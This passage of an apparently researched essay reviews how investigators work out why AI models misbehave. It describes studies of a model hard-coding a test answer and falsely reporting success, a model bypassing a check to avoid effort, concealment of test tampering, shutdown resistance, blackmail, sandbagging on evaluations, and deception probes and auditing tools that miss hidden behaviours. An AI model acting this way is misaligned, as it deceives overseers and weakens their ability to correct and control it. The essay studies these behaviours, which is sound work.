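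The definition can also give odd results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs. In one task, it added a line that returned the expected value for that test's exact input, then reported that all tests had passed. It never mentioned the contradiction. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs, but in 70 of them it explained the conflict clearly and asked the team to correct the test.

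Kimi K3 plainly recognised the conflict in those 70 runs, so it seems to meet the definition of misalignment. Gemini didn't mention the conflict, so it is more likely than Kimi to have made a mistake, although it wrote a line of code for a single test, which suggests that it had noticed the problem too. Most people would still rather work with Kimi. An investigator should therefore report separately whether a model concealed what it did and whether it knew it was breaking a rule.

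### How to investigate an action

*Model Incrimination*, the group's paper, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought in many runs for ideas about what might be driving its behavior. They do not treat this reasoning as proof, since it may be unfaithful. They then test each idea by changing the prompt or the environment (the files and tools the model can use) and rerunning the task many times.

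Nobody can look up the true motive at the end, so the investigators rely on agreement between independent tests.

Model forensics has a large advantage over fire investigation because a developer can rerun a model in the same situation with one sentence changed. This works only if the developer saved the messages and files from the original run. If the model used live websites, it may be impossible to recreate the situation exactly.

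The group used the protocol to study why Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts. They told the model to add an automatic check to a library of code and save its work, but existing errors in the library made the check fail and blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the block without fixing the errors, against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

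The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The group concluded that the model favours courses of action that take less effort.

It was harder to find out whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. The group let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, reasoning that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. The model did not do this, but a model that suspected a test or did not understand the choice might have behaved the same way. The group therefore reported finding no substantial evidence of misalignment, which is a weaker claim than having evidence that there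 was none.

The protocol can also reveal a motive that the action does not suggest. In another of Singh and Kroiz's experiments, models took an easy mathematics test and then had to report anything suspicious about it. Each had read a note in which a supposed earlier copy of itself said it had secretly made the test easy so that nobody could assess models for use in autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs. An objection to autonomous weapons would explain this well.

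But when a whistleblowing developer had tampered instead, for the same reason, R1 concealed it in only 7.4 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "We are the same model, so we must be consistent." R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, which is evidence against another explanation Singh and Kroiz considered, that R1 found a note from itself more believable. When they repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy as R1 wrote its reasoning, concealment fell to 33 percent. Both kinds of test therefore indicate that consistency with the earlier copy mattered, although much of the concealment remained after the second.

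### The funding email

In their most detailed case, Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a fictional drone company sought money from investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to track the Rohingya minority. Kimi K2.5 added these concerns to the email in 65 percent of runs. In most of the other runs, it either improved the pitch without mentioning them or refused the task.

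The model's reasoning included several possible motives for disclosure: human rights, the law, the risk to investors and the automated workflow's lack of supervision. The researchers changed the scenario to test each one, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether the resulting emails disclosed the surveillance.

| Change to the scenario | Runs in which the model disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
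| Ordinary business content replaces the surveillance | 0% |
| The product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
| The sentence about the unsupervised workflow is gone | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review states that the work is lawful | 56% |
| The client is in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |
| Several motives removed together, with the client in Sweden | about 3% |

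The second row shows that Kimi K2.5 was responding to the surveillance rather than adding warnings to every investor email. Switching the surveillance to vehicles removed most of the ethical content. This change had the largest effect of any aimed at a single motive, about three times that of the changes aimed at the law or the risk to investors. Singh and Kroiz conclude that ethical concern was the main driver but not the only one.

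The five single changes from vehicles to Sweden lowered the rate by 70 points in total, more than the 65 points there were to lose. Some of the motives must overlap or depend on one another, so these figures can't be read as each motive's share of the behaviour.

A motive can also seem unimportant because a stronger one is enough to produce the behavior without it. Moving the client to Sweden made little difference by itself, and after the researchers had removed several other motives, it lowered the disclosure rate only from 18 to 13 percent. But when they also removed the signs that the original email was misleading, the move cut the rate from 19 percent to 3. An investigator who had tested the country only in the original scenario would probably have ruled it out as a motive.

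Tracking vehicles instead of a persecuted minority probably also improves the company's legal position and its reputation with investors, which makes the size of the ethical effect even less certain. Some of the 30-point drop may come from these legal and reputational motives. On the other hand, the change did not remove every ethical concern, since the model still gave ethical reasons in 26 percent of runs.

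### The reasons the model gave

Singh and Kroiz also required Kimi K2.5 to write a short note explaining each change to the email. The motives it mentioned most often were not the ones with the largest effects:

| Motive | Notes that mention it | Fall in disclosure when the scenario removes or counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 9 points |
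| Ethical concerns | 84% | 30 points |

Counting the stated reasons alone would have put investors first and ethics last. But the model was explaining edits to an email for investors, so it would be expected to mention investors whatever had led it to disclose. It also usually mentioned several motives at once, and a count of mentions does not show how much weight each one had.

The model's answers were more informative when it had to rank its top five motives. It most often put human rights first, the law second, and investors below both. The experiments also found that human rights mattered most. Forced ranking might not work as well elsewhere, since the model could have put human rights first because that is the most respectable answer.

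The results for different recipients complicate the conclusion about ethics. With the surveillance content unchanged, Kimi K2.5 disclosed it in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 65 percent of those to new investors and 56 percent of those to a possible buyer. The rate was only 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator and 11 percent for landlords. If the model's main goal were to stop the surveillance, it would have good reason to tell a reporter or a regulator.

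Singh and Kroiz infer that the model was protecting recipients who had money at stake. They asked it about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, and all 70 times it chose this explanation over holding the company to account. They treat these answers only as supporting evidence. A simpler possibility is that the model mentions a client's human rights record when it is relevant, as it is to an investment decision but not to a letter to a landlord. The model may disclose serious wrongdoing mainly to people whose decisions depend on knowing about it, in which case the ethical content and the recipient would both matter.

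Suspecting a test could also have affected how Kimi K2.5 behaved. In fewer than 10 percent of runs, it wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved much the same in those runs as in the rest. But a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. The findings also apply only to Kimi K2.5, because DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed the surveillance.

### Resistance to shutdown

A much better-known experiment seemed to show models trying to stay switched on. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a list of mathematics problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the models received notice that their machine was about to shut down. Some of them disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems.

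The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of the evidence, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. It adds that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

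One explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown is self-preservation. Another is that the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published by Rajamanoharan and Nanda in 2025, supports the second explanation. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

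Palisade Research had also tried clearer instructions, with a different result. In its most explicit prompt, it told models that they must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. Surprisingly, the published study also found that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Because the behaviour is so sensitive to wording, one prompt that removes the resistance does not show that every clear prompt would.

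Critics of the ambiguity explanation doubt that the original instructions were very unclear. One critic compared them to telling someone to take a math quiz and to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it, and few people given those instructions would hide the pen.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A co-author of the shutdown study later wrote that both attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than to a general wish to survive. A model with a general wish to survive would resist shutdown even with nothing left to do. The mathematics experiment cannot distinguish such a wish from a drive to complete tasks, because there was always another problem to solve.

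The behaviour can do harm under either explanation, because a machine that prevents its own shutdown to finish a quiz is still running when somebody wanted it off. But the two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, and a developer who removed the conflict between instructions would fix only one of the problems.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) separated some of the possible causes by deciding in advance what to vary. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs.

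When the official procedure could not work, the rate rose from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect, and adding language about existential stakes had almost none. Models took an allowed shortcut less often when it was no longer useful. These results are more consistent with a tendency to finish the task than with a response to dramatic threats. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they measured behaviour, not hidden goals.

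They also reviewed the records of 83 genuine shortcuts for signs that the models knew the rules. In 69 of them, the model acted after opening the policy or another document that set the relevant limit. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, although a model can open a document without understanding it.

### Blackmail and one line of a prompt

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Mia Hopman and colleagues later examined how much this depended on a line in the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When they removed the line, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 percent to 18 percent.

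Singh's group includes this among ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. The line seems to encourage the model to think of itself as an agent with goals to defend, and few real users would write it. So the 86 percent figure is a poor guide to how the model would behave without such encouragement.

The experiment's evidence about motive is less clear. The line might have given the model a goal it would not otherwise have had. Or it might have led the model to think harder about a threat that already mattered to it, just as removing the sentence about supervision made Kimi K2.5 less likely to act on its concerns. Both explanations predict a large drop, and under either one an 18 percent rate of blackmail is not negligible.

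In a separate test, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on whether they went on to blackmail anyone. This is evidence against self-preservation as the main cause, although a motive can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. The lower rates do not explain why the earlier models resorted to blackmail.

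### Why o3 got its sums wrong

The sharpest disagreement concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Singh and Kroiz gave models ten easy arithmetic questions and a documentation file. According to the file, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent and would train it to forget arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5 percent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 percent. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores led to the penalty, only 5 of 432 runs scored low, so the questions were not too hard.

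A model that wanted to be deployed, or to keep its abilities, would have a reason to fail. But R1's reasoning was full of uncertainty about what the user wanted. The prompt began by explaining that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 sometimes read this, together with the rule, as an instruction to score low.

The researchers made two sets of changes to remove this confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one, they deleted the opening sentence about deployment, labelled the rule as a comment for developers and made the documentation longer. In the other, they moved the rule into a record of past edits, where they stated that the rule still applied but the model was not supposed to see it. Combined changes reduced sandbagging to 4.2 percent for R1 and to zero for o3. Singh and Kroiz wrote that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour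 in both models, but elsewhere said they were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on a more detailed study of o3, disagreed. That study had varied the consequence of a high score, and the model sandbagged only when the consequence was losing deployment or abilities. Schoen argued that if o3 had merely mistaken a description of consequences for an instruction, it should have made the same mistake with the other consequences.

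Singh's group reasonably replied that a confused model would also sandbag in just those cases, because only a consequence about deployment conflicts with an opening sentence about deployment. Schoen then produced results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs for each condition. In many of them, o3 still sandbagged significantly when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, and it did not do so significantly for any other consequence. Singh's group accepted that this answered its objection.

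Schoen also objected to the method. He would bet that some combination of changes can almost always make a misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance should not reassure anyone. He added that models often reason their way to the convenient conclusion that the user wanted what they did. A model's apparent confusion might then be an excuse produced by its motive rather than an alternative explanation for the misbehaviour.

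The group replied that it had designed the changes to remove only confusion, developed them on R1, and then applied them to o3 without further adjustment, rather than trying changes until one worked. This guards against choosing the changes to suit the result, but it does not guarantee that they affected only confusion. For instance, moving the rule into a record of old edits may also have made the threat less prominent.

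The group withdrew its strong conclusion about o3, called the wording an oversight, and agreed that it should have discussed the earlier study. It considered the confusion explanation consistent with its results but "far from conclusive". Schoen agreed that confusion could explain what o3 did in the group's version of the test, which had different documentation from the original. He claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging across all the versions was an attempt to avoid the consequences.

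Schoen has the stronger argument on that limited claim. Anyone who still thinks o3 was only confused would have to suppose that it assumed its developers wanted it deployed even when the prompt didn't hint at this. It remains unclear how much of the sandbagging came from each cause. The case of R1 is also unresolved, since the group is still confident about it and Schoen took no firm view. The group agreed that it would be worth varying the consequences for R1 as well, with the sentence about deployment removed.

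### Matching claims to evidence

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep such disputes clear. It reviews research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception and self-preservation, and distinguishes three levels of evidence by what each allows researchers to claim.

| Level | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model does something at a certain rate, in a stated setting and by a stated method of scoring | Kimi K2.5 discloses the surveillance in 65% of runs |
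| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful or otherwise important effect in realistic use | Investors who read the email change their decision |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor produces the behaviour, and rival explanations have failed | The ethical content makes disclosure more likely |

The levels can be studied in any order. Nobody has tested the functional example, so Singh and Kroiz don't know what effect the emails would have on anyone, but they still have evidence about what caused Kimi K2.5's disclosures. The factor at the third level may be a sentence in the prompt, something in the model's training or a mechanism inside it. Showing that a sentence in the prompt matters is therefore not enough to show that the model has a lasting goal.

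Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers who use words like "self-preservation" are making a claim at the third level, while their experiments often provide evidence only at the first. They give the shutdown study as an example. Even evidence at the first level can be unreliable. When the team scored the same model answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

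One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous. Companies and governments delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by asking for more research long after the harm was apparent. If missing a dangerous model would be far worse than a false alarm, developers should act on weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues accept this, and think behavioural evidence alone can justify closer investigation and incident reporting. But they demand that people who act on uncertain evidence describe it as uncertain. A developer could decide not to release o3 because it might be sandbagging to get deployed, without claiming that it was.

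### When "it was only confused" is the mistake

Innocent explanations need evidence too. "The model was confused" is a claim about what caused its behaviour, just as "the model wanted to survive" is, so it belongs at the third level and has to explain the evidence better than rival explanations do. Schoen reports that people at AI companies tend to assume confusion by default. They may find confusion a tempting explanation, as some fire investigators found arson, because it is always available and hard to refute.

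Singh's group chose its ten innocent explanations to illustrate that alarming behaviour can be innocent, so they do not show how often it is. Most of the group's own investigations also ended with a less worrying explanation than the behaviour had first suggested. This may be because current models seldom have bad motives, or because the methods are better at finding innocent explanations than at confirming guilty ones. To find out, researchers need to test the methods on models they know have bad motives, such as models they trained to have them.

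If clearer instructions stop the sandbagging, that is stronger evidence of mere confusion when they would rarely stop it in a model that was partly seeking deployment. As a made-up example, suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and clearer instructions would stop the sandbagging 95 percent of the time if the model was only confused. If they would also stop it 60 percent of the time in a model partly seeking deployment, then seeing it stop raises the probability of mere confusion from 50 percent to just 61 percent. If they would stop it only 10 percent of the time in such a model, the probability rises to 90 percent.

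Schoen disagrees with Singh's group mainly about that second rate, and neither has measured it. An investigator can still make the test stricter by choosing in advance some changes that should affect only a confused model and others that should affect only a model seeking deployment, then trying both. Clearer instructions were a change of the first kind and different consequences were a change of the second, and both affected o3's behavior.

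## What looking inside a model adds

A developer can record every number inside a language model while it writes an answer, whereas nobody can recover the full history of a burnt room. But the record is a list of billions of numbers, and none of them is labelled with a reason such as "refused because of the address". Somebody still has to infer the reason from the numbers, and more than one reason may fit them.

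A language model is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Its weights are learned during training and determine how strongly each neuron affects the next layer. Its activity is the set of values the neurons take for a particular input. To explain a behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries it out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that describing the activity one piece at a time is not enough, because many behaviours come from components that interact across layers.

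### Many circuits for one task

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of such explanations rule out all but one. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network it was carried out.

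The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. For each one, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still got every answer right. They found 85 circuits that did. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fit the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, or about 536 per circuit on average.

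A perfect circuit could produce the right answers by itself, but that does not show that the network relies on it, just as showing that petrol would leave a certain mark does not show that petrol left it. Méloux and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. For each of two candidate methods, they searched for groups of neurons that might represent the method's intermediate steps. They then set those neurons to the values they would have had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. This time 159 matches passed perfectly, with some for each method.

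Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the stricter test rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

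These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and they had a lot of spare capacity because their tasks were easy. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four tasks at once, the number of explanations fell. A language model performs far more tasks, so it may have less room for redundant circuits. Nobody can check this by testing every possible circuit in a language model, and the researchers reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

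### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The scanner had measured so many spots that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

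Méloux's group borrowed the idea for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to recognise whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing even on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights.

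A network with random weights still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "superb" and which with "dreadful". The probe then shows that the activity contains information about the review, but not that the network computed the reviewer's opinion or would use it.

The group's remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If m of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of so good a result by chance is at most about

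p = (1 + m) / 101.

On the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin. The comparison did support a finding when the group trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity. There, the model's final layers clearly did better than random layers. Comparing with random networks, like burning a room without petrol, tests whether the same result appears without the supposed cause.

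### Probes that flag honest text

Developers want a probe that detects when a model is lying. Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested two existing deception probes on text that was false or came from a liar's script but was not meant to fool anyone. In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing the part of a student and recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In another, the user had proposed a game of "wrong answers only".

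| Honest text | Share the probes flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answers games, counterfactual statements and recital | 87% to 100% |
| Answers in the character of a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |
| Answers in the character of an alien, and paraphrases or translations of a lie | Under 36% |

Even if a probe that flags 87 percent of sarcastic remarks also caught every real lie, its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, for telling lies from sarcasm. An alarm would raise a 50 percent prior probability of a lie to 53 percent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, falsehood or the general topic of deception, though they say other probes may do better. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested several detectors on one of Meta's Llama models, also reports failures on role-play.

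A probe can do well on average and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for agents that falsify information. Given one run with falsification and one without, it would rank them correctly about 98 percent of the time. But with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless turns (single steps in a run), it caught only 57 percent of the runs with falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 19 percent. These false alarms are counted per turn, so a longer run is more likely to contain one. If they were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 percent setting.

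The runs came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the text of those runs. The probe may be useful for screening transcripts, but it had no access to whatever caused Gemini to falsify anything.

### Interventions, and explanations for a purpose

Researchers can sometimes remove the ambiguity completely by changing part of a network and watching what happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B that each copy X, and an output Y that is 1 if either neuron is 1, so Y always equals X. A circuit with only A explains this perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

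Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. The researcher in this example knew which two neurons to change, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only for certain inputs, and finding the interventions that separate them is an unsolved problem. The 159 matches in the "exclusive or" network had already passed one kind of intervention test.

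Interventions can still support a narrower claim. In a 2024 experiment that Gupta and colleagues praise, Andy Arditi's group found a pattern of activity that seemed to make models refuse harmful requests. When the group removed it, the models stopped refusing, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pattern matters for refusal, even if many circuits could produce or use it.

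Some philosophers and engineers take the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling what a model does, and that several explanations may qualify. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists successfully use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

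This is enough only if the surviving explanations agree on the answer to the question someone is asking. Suppose a thousand circuits could account for a refused loan. If all of them use the applicant's address, the address mattered, whichever circuit is right. If only half of them use it, the applicant still doesn't know whether it mattered. Similarly, you can work out an ice cube's weight from its puddle, but not its shape. Researchers should therefore report every explanation that passes their tests, as the dead salmon paper recommends, and not just the one their method happened to find.

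### Models with a planted secret

Test burns such as ATF's showed how well fire investigators could find an origin that the testers already knew. Researchers can similarly test the people and programs that investigate AI models by training a model to behave oddly and asking an investigator to identify the odd behavior. They call the trained model a model organism.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. At first, the models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour in about 51 percent of tests. The team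 then trained all the models not to confess, and the more effective of two methods reduced that rate to about 2 percent.

The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with its target in every condition, and in most it had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and the team counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
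|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Adding activity associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools do not look inside the target. For example, when the target wrote messages as if it were the user, it often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, so the investigator learned whom to impersonate. The tools worked only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, and otherwise did no better than ordinary chat.

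Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The honesty tool did harm partly because it made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, which the investigator then followed up.

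This ranking depends on the particular tools as well as the general approach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way of adding activity associated with honesty to a model. On the models trained on documents, this method found the hidden behaviour 83 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original honesty tool. It did about as well as the best tool that does not look inside the model.

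The benchmark has a gap similar to one in arson cases, because it doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. All 56 models had one, and the investigator could make ten guesses without penalty. The scores therefore measure only how often it named the real behaviour.

### Explanations that predict

Finding out what a model does is also different from finding out why. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation of why a model behaves as it does by whether it helps someone predict how the behaviour will change when the prompt changes. The paper's system, CHIVE, collects odd behaviours that nobody planted. An AI investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and has the model answer each version 30 times.

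In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

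The team used thousands of these experiments to test three tools that translate a model's activity into words or labelled features. An AI predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. Predictors that could also use one of the tools did no better than those without one, and this held for predictors from three companies.

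The tools' output sometimes changed the predictions. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but those were normally visible in the transcript already. The predictor needed the connection between them, and one tool's output linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Even a complete reading of the activity at one moment can leave the cause unclear, just as a complete list of what was in a room may not identify which item started the fire.

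Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained each of two models on the results of experiments on itself and on the other. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour just as well, which does not support the idea that a model has special access to its own reasons.

The test covers only cases where developers don't need the tools, because they can get the answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. They most want to look inside a model when no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't write that. Some of those behaviours may be easier to interpret from the model's internals than a coding mistake, but the tools' failure on simple cases is still a bad sign for harder ones.

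Anthropic's own reports on new models have included statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive when they are based on readings of the model's internal activity, and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

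### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests on planted behaviours, possibly because planting a behaviour leaves unusual traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. The differences in activity revealed the subject of the extra training even when both models were processing unrelated web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the differences related to cookery whatever the text was about. An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model.

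An investigator can find such a behaviour by looking inside the model for an unexpected concept. This would not have worked for Gemma's coding error, because two words in the prompt caused it, and one would expect to find them there.

Mixing unrelated text into the extra training mostly removed the traces, so the traces partly reflect how researchers make model organisms. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this further with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly with the method. Models that learned the habit during a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise, were often among the hardest for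 the tools to interpret. Models that learned it by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still.

These models had about a billion parameters and trivial habits, so the results may not carry over to a large model with a dangerous habit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar connection in medical models, where measures of how realistic a model organism was correlated with how easily investigators could audit it. Planted and natural behaviours both have drawbacks as test cases. Researchers know what they put in when they plant a behaviour, but it may be unnaturally easy to find. They can be sure of the cause of a natural behaviour only if changing the prompt reveals it, and those may be the cases in which they least need to look inside the model.
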